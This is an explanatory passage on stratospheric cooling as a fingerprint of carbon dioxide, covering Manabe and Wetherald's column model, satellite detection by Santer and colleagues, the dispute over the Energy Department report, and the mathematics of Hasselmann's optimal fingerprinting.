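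In a different atmosphere, carbon dioxide can warm the stratosphere. *Stratospheric Temperatures and Water Loss from Moist Greenhouse Atmospheres of Earth-like Planets* (2015) describes simulations of a planet with a surface at 320 K and an extremely cold stratosphere, without the solar heating that ozone provides on Earth. Raising carbon dioxide to 0.3% and then 10% of the air made that stratosphere warmer, because its only significant source of heat was the infrared that carbon dioxide absorbed from below. The toy model gives no change in that situation rather than a warming, but the simulations support its main point, that the cooling on Earth depends largely on the sunlight ozone absorbs.

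### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald found that carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, using a model of a single column of air representing the global average. Manabe had designed the model partly to test the radiation calculations needed for a three-dimensional climate model.

*Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) describes how Manabe's model worked. The model calculated how much sunlight and infrared the water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone at each height absorbed and emitted, and changed the temperatures accordingly. Wherever the air then cooled with height faster than 6.5 K per kilometre, the model adjusted it back to that rate, as a crude substitute for simulating the rise of warm air. It repeated these steps until the temperatures stopped changing. The stratosphere never cooled with height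 fast enough to need the adjustment, so radiation alone set the temperature there.

Earlier researchers had used most of these ingredients, but never all in one model. Some had treated radiation carefully but considered only the surface's energy budget, which gives unreliable answers because convection carries so much heat away from the ground. Manabe and Wetherald also held relative humidity constant, so warmer air contained more water vapour. Because water vapour is a greenhouse gas, this assumption nearly doubled the surface warming.

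They ran the column with 150, 300 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The middle value was close to the concentration in the early 20th century. Halving the carbon dioxide from that value cooled the surface by 2.28°C, and doubling it warmed the surface by 2.36°C, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). The troposphere changed in the same direction as the surface, but the stratosphere warmed with half the carbon dioxide and cooled with double, and these changes were larger at greater heights. Jeevanjee (2026) writes in *Stratospheric cooling explained* that the result was initially surprising. He puts the cooling for each doubling at almost nothing near the base of the stratosphere and about 10°C at the top.

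The surface figure is close to modern estimates partly by luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues explain that the model left out changes in clouds and surface reflectivity, both of which add to warming, and that errors in its radiation scheme happened to make up for the omission. The stratospheric result is less likely to be right by luck, because it depends on the radiation balance and not on clouds or snow. Nearly every later simulation of human-caused warming has reproduced it, beginning with the pair's own three-dimensional model of 1975.

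This prediction was published twelve years before the satellite record for the middle and upper stratosphere began in 1979. Satellites have since recorded cooling there that gets stronger with height, though ozone loss caused part of it.

Manabe's model experiment showed the pattern of temperature change that carbon dioxide would cause, so researchers knew what to look for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences goes too far when it credits him with having "confirmed" that carbon dioxide caused the temperature change, because in 1967 nobody knew how the temperature of the upper stratosphere had been changing.

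### Why the cooling grows with height

For nearly sixty years, models agreed on the size and shape of the cooling, but no one had a good theory of either. Jeevanjee suggests some reasons for the delay. Researchers were more interested in how the cooling altered the heat balance of the troposphere, and after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 they turned to ozone. Grey models helped little because they produce unrealistic temperatures in the stratosphere.

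A theory that Cohen and colleagues offered in May 2026 starts from the fact that carbon dioxide absorbs very strongly at the centre of its 15-micrometre band and less and less towards the edges. Near the centre, the carbon dioxide above a layer of stratospheric air may absorb the layer's emissions before they reach space, while far from the centre the layer hardly emits anything. The layer can therefore lose heat to space effectively only at wavelengths in between, where the gas is neither too opaque nor too transparent. Cohen and colleagues call the extent of this range the "Goldilocks width".

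Extra carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque at every wavelength, so the effective range moves outwards from the centre of the band. The effect of this shift depends on height.

In the lower stratosphere, up to about 20 km, the air already emits to space at the edges of carbon dioxide's absorption band. Adding carbon dioxide stops this emission from reaching space at some wavelengths and allows it at about as many others. The total width of the wavelength ranges that reach space barely changes, so the temperature barely changes either.

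Higher up, there is much less carbon dioxide overhead, so the air emits from near the centre of the band, where absorption is strongest. Absorption is very strong at only a few wavelengths and somewhat weaker at many more, so the effective range gains more wavelengths than it loses when it moves outwards. The air then emits better, as the toy layer did when ε rose, and has to cool.

The size of the cooling follows from a short formula:

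ΔT ≈ −(η/α) × Δln(l) × T

Here l is the Goldilocks width, and Δln(l) is the change in its natural logarithm. When carbon dioxide doubles, Δln(l) is about 0.3 near the top of the stratosphere, which is a widening of about 35%. α, about 4, is the percentage by which carbon dioxide's emission rises when the temperature rises by 1%. The temperature T is about 260 K.

The remaining number, η, allows for the other gases. Ozone and water vapour emit infrared too, and when the layer cools they emit less, which helps to restore the balance before the temperature has fallen very far. Carbon dioxide accounts for only about 0.4 of the total change in emission, so η is 0.4. Putting the numbers in gives

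ΔT ≈ −(0.4/4) × 0.3 × 260 ≈ −8 K

for each doubling. If the emission from ozone and water vapour didn't change, η would be 1 and the cooling would be more than twice as large.

Cohen and colleagues checked the formula against a single-column model that calculates absorption at finely spaced wavelengths. The formula reproduced both the amount of cooling in the model and its increase with height. The model also broadly matched the temperature trends measured between 1980 and 2014.

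The theory is not derived entirely from first principles, because the value of η comes from detailed radiation calculations and one of the numbers describing the band comes from fitting a curve to its spectrum. The theory leaves out clouds and changes in the amount of ozone. It explains a figure that climatologists had known for decades, so the result is not a new prediction.

A few equations based on carbon dioxide's measured spectrum now give nearly the same answer for stratospheric cooling as the large climate models. This helps with attribution because, for this cooling, it weakens Parker's worry about errors that cancel out inside a model.

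The theory also ties the pattern more closely to carbon dioxide. Cohen and colleagues conclude that making the air more opaque to infrared doesn't in itself cool a stratosphere. If carbon dioxide's absorption were spread differently across its band, adding more of the gas would warm at least some levels. To mimic the fingerprint, an unlisted cause would have to reproduce a cooling that depends on the details of this spectrum, including how that cooling increases with height.

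How the new theory fits with the blocking effect is less clear. Goessling and Bathiany attributed about half of the permanent cooling to a reduced supply of infrared from below. In the new theory, by Cohen and colleagues, the infrared that carbon dioxide exchanges with the surface and the surrounding air nearly cancels out through most of the stratosphere, and the cooling comes from increased emission to space. Both accounts predict cooling, so the sign of the fingerprint doesn't depend on which is better. But Goessling and Bathiany's division of the causes relies partly on the kind of simplified model that Cohen and colleagues consider a poor guide to the stratosphere.

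The cooling also adds to the warming at the surface, so the attic analogy is backwards in this respect. A colder stratosphere sends less infrared to space, which means the planet loses less heat. Cohen and colleagues calculate that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 2.2 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere before the stratosphere has adjusted, and about 3.4 afterwards.

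### What a brighter sun would do

More sunlight would heat the surface and troposphere, which would then send more infrared upwards. It would also give the ozone more ultraviolet to absorb. Both changes warm the upper stratosphere. In the toy model, the 1% increase in Q adds 0.2 K immediately, and the remaining 0.4 K comes as the surface warms. The layer warms whenever F and Q increase together, whatever the value of ε.

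Over the 11-year solar cycle, the sun's total output changes by only about 0.1%, too little to have much effect at the surface, but the ultraviolet that ozone absorbs changes by a considerably larger percentage. Ultraviolet light also creates ozone by splitting oxygen molecules, so an active sun provides both more ultraviolet and more of the gas that absorbs it. Both effects should strengthen the warming of the stratosphere, but the simulations reviewed in 2001 generally left them out. The sun's influence is weaker in the lower stratosphere because less of this ultraviolet gets through the ozone above.

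The solar cycle provides a natural test of how a brighter sun affects the stratosphere. *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) reports a temperature cycle of roughly 11 years in satellite measurements of three layers centred about 30, 38 and 45 km up. Climate models produce it too. The upper stratosphere warms as the sun brightens and cools as the sun dims, which is what the ozone mechanism implies.

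The earlier likelihood example is most sensitive to the invented 0.05 probability that a brighter sun would cool the upper stratosphere. The natural experiment has run several times since satellite measurements began, and its results give a reason other than climate models to keep that probability low. However, it tests only short swings in the sun's brightness. A slow brightening over a century might have a different mixture of wavelengths and would give the oceans time to respond, although a warmer ocean would send up more infrared and warm the upper stratosphere further.

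A sun that grew brighter in visible light but dimmer in the ultraviolet could also warm the surface while cooling the upper stratosphere. But in the toy model, Q would have to fall by one-sixth, from 12 to 10, to match the 3.4 K of cooling produced by raising ε to 0.12. The ultraviolet that does most of the heating varies by only a few per cent between the maximum and minimum of a solar cycle. The dimming would also have to continue for decades, and scientists can check for it directly with instruments that measure sunlight above the atmosphere.

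## What balloons and satellites have found in the upper atmosphere

Carbon dioxide should cool the stratosphere most near the top, which is the hardest part to measure. Weather balloons burst far below it, and the long satellite record there comes from instruments designed to forecast weather, not to track a change of half a degree per decade. So researchers first found the fingerprint lower down.

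### The instruments

Balloon thermometers reach about 20 to 25 km. In 1996 researchers used their readings to detect the pattern of temperature change across latitudes and heights that models had predicted. Later teams confirmed this with newer models and better balloon records. But all of this work stopped in the lower stratosphere, where ozone loss strongly affects temperature but carbon dioxide has little effect.

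Satellites measure radiation that the air emits. Air absorbs some wavelengths more strongly than others, so a detector tuned to one wavelength receives most of its radiation from a certain range of heights. Microwave Sounding Units, which have flown since the late 1970s, cover the troposphere and lower stratosphere. Stratospheric Sounding Units, which measure infrared, cover roughly 25 to 50 km. Each channel averages over a layer many kilometres thick, so a reading "at 45 km" is an average centred near that height.

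The table lists the six layers from Santer and colleagues' 2023 study. The changes are straight-line trends in the global average from 1986 to 2022. The last column gives each layer's share of the total air mass that the six channels sample.

| Layer | Instrument | Height of greatest sensitivity | Change, 1986–2022 | Share of sampled air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stratosphere | Stratospheric, channel 3 | 45 km | −2.22°C | 0.4% |
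| Upper stratosphere | Stratospheric, channel 2 | 38 km | −1.95°C | 0.9% |
| Middle stratosphere | Stratospheric, channel 1 | 30 km | −1.75°C | 2.1% |
| Lower stratosphere | Microwave | 19 km | −0.56°C | 6.6% |
| Whole troposphere | Microwave | 5.6 km | +0.71°C | 39.4% |
| Lower troposphere | Microwave | 3.1 km | +0.82°C | 50.6% |

The troposphere warmed, the stratosphere cooled, and the cooling increased with height, as Manabe and Wetherald had predicted in 1967.

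### How good the satellite data are

No single satellite has flown for the whole period, so researchers must join records from many instruments. Satellites also lose height and drift, so the time of day when they pass over a given place changes. Three groups correct for these problems in different ways: Remote Sensing Systems, a company in California; the University of Alabama in Huntsville; and the Center for Satellite Applications and Research (STAR), part of the US weather and ocean agency. The Alabama record shows less warming in the lower troposphere than the Remote Sensing Systems record.

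The channel for the middle of the troposphere also picks up some radiation from the stratosphere, so stratospheric cooling hides part of the warming below. Santer and colleagues removed this effect with a standard formula, which for latitudes within 30° of the equator is

whole troposphere = 1.1 × middle troposphere − 0.1 × lower stratosphere.

As a hypothetical example, if the middle channel warmed by 0.50°C while the lower stratosphere cooled by 0.50°C, the corrected warming would be (1.1 × 0.50) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 0.60°C. Nearer the poles, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.2 because the stratosphere contributes more to the middle channel's reading there.

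The record for the top three layers is less reliable. It begins in 1979, but several channels have gaps before 1986, and from 2006 it relies on data from a newer microwave instrument, which STAR has merged with the older data. Two groups at first derived markedly different temperature histories from the Stratospheric Sounding Units. Their newer versions agree more closely, but Santer and colleagues caution that this does not mean the remaining errors are negligible.

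A fingerprint study needs temperatures at each latitude as well as a global average, and only STAR provides temperatures by latitude for the upper stratosphere. If the STAR data contained an error that varied with latitude, researchers would have no second data set of the same kind to check it against.

### Searching for the pattern

Santer and colleagues were the first to look for a fingerprint extending from the lower troposphere to the upper stratosphere. They used simulations from CMIP6, an international project in which modelling centres run the same set of experiments. They needed models that extend high enough to simulate what the highest satellite channel would measure, and many do not. They also required a full treatment of volcanic haze, because Pinatubo erupted during the period they studied, and they rejected a model whose lower stratosphere sometimes warmed for a month or two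 for no physical reason.

The nine remaining models had a total of 32 runs with historical human and natural forcings, which the researchers extended from 2014 to 2022 using a high-emissions scenario. To estimate the noise, they used the last 450 years of each model's control run, 4,050 years in total. Using the same length from every model prevented the longest runs from dominating the estimate.

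They then averaged the forced runs and divided the result into 36 latitude bands and six layers, giving 216 temperature series. The fingerprint, F, is the one fixed pattern that accounts for as much of the change in these series over time as possible. Statisticians call it the first empirical orthogonal function. It accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the averaged simulations, so a single pattern growing steadily stronger describes them well.

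The next step, called projection, reduces each year of observations to a single number that measures how closely that year resembles the fingerprint:

Z(t) = sum over all latitudes x and layers p of T(x, p, t) × F(x, p)

Here T is the temperature's departure from its 1986–2022 average. The researchers also weighted each latitude band by its area.

In a made-up example with two layers, F is −1 in the upper stratosphere and +0.4 in the troposphere. In the first year, the upper stratosphere is 1.0°C warmer than its average for the period and the troposphere is 0.4°C cooler, so Z = −1.0 − 0.16 = −1.16. By the last year, both departures are the same size but have the opposite sign, so Z = +1.16. Cooling above and warming below both raise Z. If both layers warmed by 1°C instead, Z would fall by 0.6, because the stratosphere's warming would lower it by 1 and the troposphere's would raise it by only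 0.4.

The signal is the trend in Z, which measures how quickly the atmosphere is coming to resemble the fingerprint. To find out what trends chance could produce, the researchers projected the control runs onto the same fingerprint and calculated the trend in each of 109 separate 37-year periods. The noise is the standard deviation of those trends, and dividing the signal by it gives the signal-to-noise ratio. This simple form of the method omits the weighting that optimal fingerprinting uses to suppress noise.

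### A ratio of 38

Santer and colleagues regard a ratio above 3 as unlikely to come from internal variability alone. The second column below gives their ratios for the full 37 years. The third gives each ratio divided by 3, which is how many times larger than the simulated variability the real climate's variability would have to be to bring the ratio down to 3.

| Layers included | Signal-to-noise ratio | Factor needed to reach 3 |
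|---|---|---|
| Troposphere (two layers) | 4.6 to 6.6 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere (three layers) | 6.7 to 9.0 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| All six layers | 37.3 to 38.7 | 12 to 13 |
| Middle and upper stratosphere (three layers) | 49.3 | 16 |

Each range covers three combinations of satellite data. The six-layer range is narrow partly because all three combinations use the same STAR data for the top layers, so it is a poor guide to errors in those layers. The figure of 49.3 has no range because only one data set was available.

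The third column is the most useful way to read these results. The probability implied by a ratio of 38 is too small to measure with 109 simulated periods. Calculating it requires assuming that the noise follows a bell curve far beyond anything in the simulations. A factor of 12 is easier to assess. Katzav's concern that models may underestimate internal variability has some force for the troposphere alone, where an error of a factor of 1.5 might be enough to undermine the result. For all six layers together, the models would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and Santer and colleagues found no evidence of an error that large.

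Adding the upper layers raises the ratio partly because they cooled by about 2°C, while the troposphere warmed by less than 1°C. The noise is also low. Temperatures in the upper stratosphere can vary widely from month to month, especially over the Arctic, where they sometimes jump within days in winter, but these swings largely cancel over decades. In each of the top three layers, the observed cooling was more than ten times the typical 37-year trend in the control runs.

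The spatial pattern of natural variability also makes the fingerprint easier to detect in the stratosphere. Air there slowly rises in the tropics and sinks nearer the poles, a flow called the Brewer–Dobson circulation. When the flow strengthens, the tropics cool and the higher latitudes warm, and when it weakens the reverse happens. The fingerprint has cooling at every latitude, so these opposite changes mostly cancel when the data are projected onto it. In the troposphere, natural patterns such as those from El Niño look more like the fingerprint, so more of their variation remains in the projection.

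Haze from the Pinatubo eruption warmed the stratosphere and cooled the troposphere, the opposite of the fingerprint, so the signal dropped in 1991. The signal then rose quickly until about 1997, because the stratosphere was cooling back to normal as well as responding to human influence. A trend that ended in the late 1990s would have overstated the human contribution. The eruption matters less over 37 years. In a 2026 talk, *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, Santer extended the analysis to 2025 and again found a signal far outside the range of the control runs.

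### Which choices matter

The calculation gives all six layers equal weight, although the top three contain only 3.4% of the sampled air. This arguably gives too much weight to a very thin part of the atmosphere. When Santer and colleagues weighted each layer by its mass instead, the ratio fell to about a quarter of its former value, which works out to between 9 and 10, but they could still identify the fingerprint in every satellite data set and every forced run.

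Equal weighting seems better for identifying a cause, because researchers should look where the candidate causes have different effects and the noise is low, even if there is little air there. Mass would matter for measuring how much heat the atmosphere had gained.

Neighbouring channels among the six also measure some of the same air, so their agreement might make the evidence look stronger than it is. When the researchers kept only the highest stratospheric channel and the channels for the lower stratosphere and lower troposphere, the signal-to-noise ratio still exceeded 35. Dropping the other three weakened the signal but reduced the noise by a similar proportion.

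In another test, which had more effect, the researchers subtracted each layer's global average change, leaving only the differences between latitudes. This greatly lowered the ratio and made the fingerprint harder to detect. When they instead subtracted one average for the whole stratosphere and another for the whole troposphere, which kept the pattern of cooling increasing with height, they could still identify the fingerprint with confidence. The evidence therefore comes mainly from how temperature change varies with height, and much less from how it varies with latitude.

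### The models cool too much

For 1986 to 2022, the models simulate significantly more cooling in the middle and upper stratosphere than the satellites recorded, and on average more warming in the troposphere. In the satellite data, the upper stratosphere cooled most over the Arctic, but most of the models don't show this pattern.

Chance explains part of the gap between simulations and observations in the troposphere. A slow natural swing in the Pacific held down the real warming, while the simulations have their own swings at other times. Chance is a poor explanation higher up, where internal variability is small enough to make the fingerprint easy to detect and too small to account for the gap. Santer and colleagues think errors in the forcings used in the simulations are a more plausible cause, but they can't rule out errors in how the models respond or in the satellite data.

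The mismatch has little effect on the detection. The signal is the trend in the real observations, and the models supply only the pattern to look for and the noise to compare it with. If the simulated cooling has the right shape but is too strong, the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. The mismatch would matter far more in calculating from these data how much of the change each forcing caused.

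A larger problem is that the calculation alone does not show that the pattern is "a unique fingerprint of greenhouse gas forcing", as the paper concludes. The ratio compares the observations only with internal variability, so by itself it establishes detection but not the cause. The simulations behind the fingerprint included every major forcing at once, so they do not isolate greenhouse gases, although human influences dominate over this period. The argument against the sun comes from physics, because a brighter sun would have warmed the upper stratosphere. That argument does not exclude ozone loss, which also cools the upper stratosphere.

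### Separating carbon dioxide from ozone loss

In the last decades of the 20th century, falling ozone and rising carbon dioxide both cooled the stratosphere, so carbon dioxide alone can't explain the size of the cooling in those decades. This doesn't weaken the evidence for human influence, because people caused both trends.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons, then provided something close to an experiment. Ozone began to recover early in the 21st century while carbon dioxide kept rising. At any height where ozone loss had caused most of the cooling, the cooling should have slowed sharply or stopped, whereas cooling caused mostly by carbon dioxide should have continued.

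*Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that cooling in the lower stratosphere, from about 15 to 20 km, diminished in the 21st century, largely because ozone had begun to recover. Strong cooling continued in the middle and upper stratosphere. The paper calls this cooling "unabated", which is a little too strong, since the 2023 study had found noticeably more cooling at those heights from 1986 to 2000 than from 2001 to 2022. The end of Pinatubo's warming explains some of that difference, and ozone loss probably explains some of the rest.

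The simulations follow a similar course. In 2023 Santer and colleagues compared four 25-year periods in the forced runs:

| Period | Main influences | Middle and upper stratosphere | Troposphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | Rising carbon dioxide and sulphate pollution | Cools | Little change |
| 1975–1999 | Rising carbon dioxide, ozone loss | Cools strongly | Warms |
| 2000–2024 | Rising carbon dioxide, ozone recovery | Cools, but less than in 1975–1999 | Warms more |
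| 2025–2049 | Much more carbon dioxide, ozone recovery | Cools most | Warms most |

The upper layers cooled in every period and in every run. Sulphates offset nearly all of the tropospheric warming before 1975 but barely affected the stratosphere, so carbon dioxide's effect over those years is easier to isolate in the stratosphere. Changes in ozone also affect temperatures there, however. The Antarctic ozone hole was first reported in 1985, but Guan, Santer and colleagues, in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, found that a recognisable human effect on ozone began two decades earlier.

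The satellite channel for the lower stratosphere also picks up a little radiation from the top of the tropical troposphere, which is warming, and this offsets some of the cooling in the reading. Changes in circulation affect temperatures there too. In *Recent warming of the southern Hemisphere subtropical lower stratosphere*, Sweeney, Fu and colleagues (2025) linked warming in part of the southern subtropics between 2002 and 2022 to a slowdown of the Brewer–Dobson circulation. When they removed the effect of the slowdown, the subtropical warming disappeared, and the data showed warming over Antarctica and a clearer recovery of ozone. The slower circulation had been cooling the Antarctic air and hiding both.

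### The Energy Department's claim

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright had commissioned. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, lists the five authors as himself, Judith Curry, John Christy, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer. Christy and Spencer also produce the Alabama satellite record, so the group had expertise in the data.

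In a passage on stratospheric cooling, which Santer reproduces in his 2026 talk, the five authors acknowledge that warming in the lower atmosphere with cooling in the stratosphere is a commonly cited fingerprint of human influence. But they write that "stratospheric warming since 2000 coincides with continued surface and tropospheric warming". They add that climate models don't produce this combination and that it doesn't seem to fit the pattern expected from human influence.

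If the whole stratosphere had warmed since 2000, that would be a serious objection to the carbon dioxide explanation. Carbon dioxide rose throughout the period, and its cooling effect near the top of the stratosphere should have outweighed the warming from any plausible ozone recovery. Warming there would contradict a clear prediction and favour almost any rival explanation that allowed both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere to warm, including a brighter sun.

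But the stratosphere as a whole did not warm. Santer shows satellite temperatures for layers at 25–35, 35–40 and 40–50 km, and none has warmed since 2000. The Energy Department report's statement applies only to the lower stratosphere. The fingerprint doesn't require strong cooling there after 2000, because carbon dioxide has almost no effect near the base of the stratosphere and ozone had stopped falling. A flat or slightly rising temperature at that height is roughly what the greenhouse explanation predicts.

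In their reply, a peer-reviewed comment published in February 2026, Santer and colleagues also dispute the statement about models, which they call "factually incorrect". They find that current models can reproduce the reduced cooling of the lower stratosphere in the early 21st century, and that satellite observations of the full vertical pattern are "in accord" with the simulated human influence. They are right about the direction of the trends, which is what the statement concerned. But "in accord" is a generous description of the size of the trends, given how much the models in the 2023 study overestimated the cooling.

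A related dispute concerns the tropics. In a lecture, Koonin showed a graph, absent from the Energy Department report, in which the tropical lower stratosphere had warmed by about 0.27°C per decade, and argued that the models misrepresented how the atmosphere warms. Santer, Solomon, Thompson, Fu and Andrew Dessler responded in a second paper in 2026. According to *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a scornful post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, they found observed trends within 0.1°C per decade of zero, and Christy confirmed that the data in Koonin's graph were wrong. Nobody has established how the error arose.

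The same comparison shows that the tropical lower stratosphere is a poor place to test how the models simulate human influence. The trends there are indistinguishable in the forced runs, the control runs and the observations. A small trend is about as likely with human influence as without it, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. In the layers above and below, the observed and forced trends both differ clearly from those in the control runs.

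The Energy Department dissolved the group in September 2025, after a lawsuit over how it had set the group up. In a 2026 press release, the University of East Anglia, where Santer holds an honorary post, noted that the department had not corrected or retracted the report.

### How early the cooling could have been found

The upper stratosphere has so little noise that human influence might have been detectable there long before anyone looked. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how early in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*. They imagined that scientists in 1860 had accurate global measurements of atmospheric temperature and today's climate models, and applied the standard fingerprint method to simulations starting that year.

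In this thought experiment, scientists could have identified the cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere with high confidence by about 1885, before petrol-driven cars came into use. With good measurements only from the northern mid-latitudes, they could have done so by 1894. Carbon dioxide had risen far more by 1990, yet the IPCC still couldn't claim detection. It was relying on surface records, in which internal variability is much larger relative to the signal.

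The early date surprised the researchers. Santer told KEYT, a Californian television station, that carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 50 between 2000 and 2025. A rough calculation suggests that the smaller rise could still cause enough cooling to detect. An increase of 10 parts per million from about 285 is one-twentieth of a doubling. The formula from Cohen and colleagues gives about 8°C of cooling per doubling near the top of the stratosphere, so the rise would produce about 0.4°C. In the 2023 study, a typical chance trend over 37 years was under 0.2°C, less than a tenth of the observed cooling of about 2°C. The signal in a single layer would therefore be at least twice the noise, and combining layers would help further.

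No instrument measured the stratosphere in 1885, so the experiment uses simulated observations, and the estimated date depends on the models' signal and noise. If the models overestimated the early cooling as they overestimate the recent cooling, the real signal would have become detectable later. Krakatoa erupted in 1883 and would have warmed the stratosphere for two or three years, just before the estimated date. The presentation *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) shows the simulated stratosphere already cooling between 1860 and 1882, so the early signal doesn't depend on the recovery from that eruption.

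The assumption about models matters as much as the one about instruments. Victorian scientists with perfect thermometers at 45 km would have recorded slow cooling, but without a calculation like Manabe and Wetherald's, they would have had no particular reason to link it to burning coal.

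## Finding a weak pattern in noisy data

Plain projection was enough for Santer and colleagues because the upper stratosphere has so little noise. Surface records, which are the longest, are much noisier. Klaus Hasselmann's method, optimal fingerprinting, makes better use of such data by weighting each measurement according to how noisy it is and how much change the models predict.

The best place to look for a predicted change is where it is largest relative to the noise, which may not be where the change itself is largest. In an example with invented numbers, models predict 3°C of warming in part of the Arctic and 1°C over a tropical ocean, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3°C in the Arctic and 0.5°C in the tropics. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 1 in the Arctic and 2 in the tropics, so the tropical warming is easier to detect even though it is only a third as large.

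Climatologists had often discussed which single index to watch, such as global temperature, sea ice extent or sea level. Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, treated all the measurements as potentially useful and worked out how to combine them into one number with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio.

### Why the pattern has to come first

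The method needs a predicted pattern because a climate map contains so many noisy numbers. For example, a map might have 100 independent temperatures, measured as departures from normal, each with a noise variance of 1, and a signal of total size 3 spread across them. A researcher who doesn't know the signal's pattern can only test whether the whole map is unusually far from normal. Squaring the 100 temperatures and adding them up gives about 100 from noise alone, and chance typically moves that total by about 14. The signal adds only 9, which is too little to distinguish from chance variation.

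If the researcher knows the pattern, projecting the map onto it gives a signal of 3 against noise of 1. Hasselmann compared the search without a known pattern to looking for a needle in a haystack. In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, Bjorn Stevens, a director of the institute, compares fingerprinting to the search for gravitational waves, where physicists could detect an extremely weak signal because they had already calculated its form.

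The predicted pattern has to come from a source other than the observations being tested. If researchers chose the pattern by looking at those observations, it would include some of the noise in the data, and they would then find that same noise when they ran the test.

### Deriving the best weights

The calculation uses three quantities:

- The signal pattern, g, is a list of the changes that a model predicts, with one entry for each place.
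- The covariance matrix, C, describes the noise. Its diagonal entries are the noise variances at each place. The other entries show how the noise at two places varies together, and are positive if both tend to be warm at the same time.
- The filter, f, is the list of weights that the researcher has to choose.

Multiplying each observation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, d, which Hasselmann called the detector. If the observations form a list y, then

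d = fᵀy = f₁y₁ + f₂y₂ + f₃y₃ + …

The superscript T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and summed. The predicted signal contributes fᵀg to the detector, and the noise gives it a variance of fᵀCf. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

R² = (fᵀg)² ÷ (fᵀCf).

Doubling every weight doubles both the signal and the standard deviation of the noise, so it leaves R unchanged. That makes it possible to fix fᵀg at 1 and look for the weights that give the least noise. The standard technique for minimising something under such a condition, a Lagrange multiplier λ, is to minimise

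fᵀCf − 2λ(fᵀg − 1).

At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to this expression. Setting its derivatives to zero gives Cf = λg. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, and dropping λ because it only rescales the weights, gives

f = C⁻¹g.

With these weights, R² equals gᵀC⁻¹g, the highest value that any linear weighting can reach.

If the noise at each place is independent, the formula divides each predicted change by its noise variance. The Arctic then gets a weight of 3/9, about 0.33, and the tropics get 1/0.25, which is 4. The combined signal-to-noise ratio is 2.24, slightly higher than for the tropics alone. Plain projection, which uses the predicted changes themselves as weights, gives a ratio of only 1.11 because Arctic noise dominates the sum.

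### Two places and correlated noise

An even simpler case has the same predicted change at both places, so g = (1, 1), with noise variances of 4 and 1. Plain projection adds the two temperatures. The signal is 2 and the noise variance is 4 + 1 = 5, which gives

R = 2/√5 = 0.89.

This is worse than ignoring the noisy place altogether, which would give a ratio of 1. The optimal filter is (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1). The signal falls to 1.25, but the noise variance falls to (0.25² × 4) + 1 = 1.25, so

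R = 1.25/√1.25 = 1.12.

The noisy place still contributes something, provided that its weight is small enough.

Real climate noise is correlated, because El Niño and other natural fluctuations affect many places at once. In the table, the signal and variances stay the same, and only the correlation between the noise at the two places changes. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the second weight is always set to 1.

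| Correlation of the noise | Optimal weights | Ratio with plain projection | Ratio with optimal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.40, 1) | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| 0 | (0.25, 1) | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | (−0.25, 1) | 0.70 | 1.12 |

When the correlation is negative, one place tends to be warm while the other is cool. This noise doesn't resemble the predicted warming, and it partly cancels when the temperatures are added. A positive correlation makes the noise look more like the predicted warming. At a correlation of 0.5, the noisier place adds nothing useful, so its weight drops to zero.

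When the correlation is 0.8, the noisier place has a negative weight, even though the model predicts warming there. Its reading is now used mainly to estimate the noise at the quieter place. If the noisier place is unusually warm, the quieter one is probably too warm by chance as well, and subtracting a quarter of the noisier place's reading corrects for this. The filter gives less weight to the pattern in which both places warm together, because internal variability produces that pattern so often.

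Some earlier studies divided by the noise at each grid point but ignored the correlations between points. Hegerl and North (1997), in *Comparison of Statistically Optimal Approaches to Detecting Anthropogenic Climate Change*, point out that this is not optimal, though it avoids the difficulty of estimating the covariances.

The entries in g can also be different years. Hasselmann's 1979 paper dealt with a change that was constant in time, and in 1993 he extended the method to changes that develop over time. For a steady warming trend, using the filter that matches the signal pattern is the same as an ordinary straight-line fit to the data. He showed that this is optimal only if the noise in each year is independent of the noise in other years. When slow fluctuations dominate, the best filter gives more weight to the beginning and end of the record. If the noise is a random walk, where each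 year's noise is the previous year's plus a new random step, the difference between the first and last values contains all the information about the trend.

### The signal pattern and the optimal filter

Climatologists use "fingerprint" for two things. Hasselmann reserved the word for the optimal filter, f, and called g the signal pattern. Many other researchers, including Santer and colleagues in their satellite studies, use "fingerprint" for g, the pattern that a cause should leave. The filter and the signal pattern are proportional only in special cases, such as when the noise is independent and equally large everywhere.

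A map of g shows where the models predict warming and cooling, while a map of f shows how much each place counts in the test. A negative value of f at some place doesn't mean the models predict cooling there.

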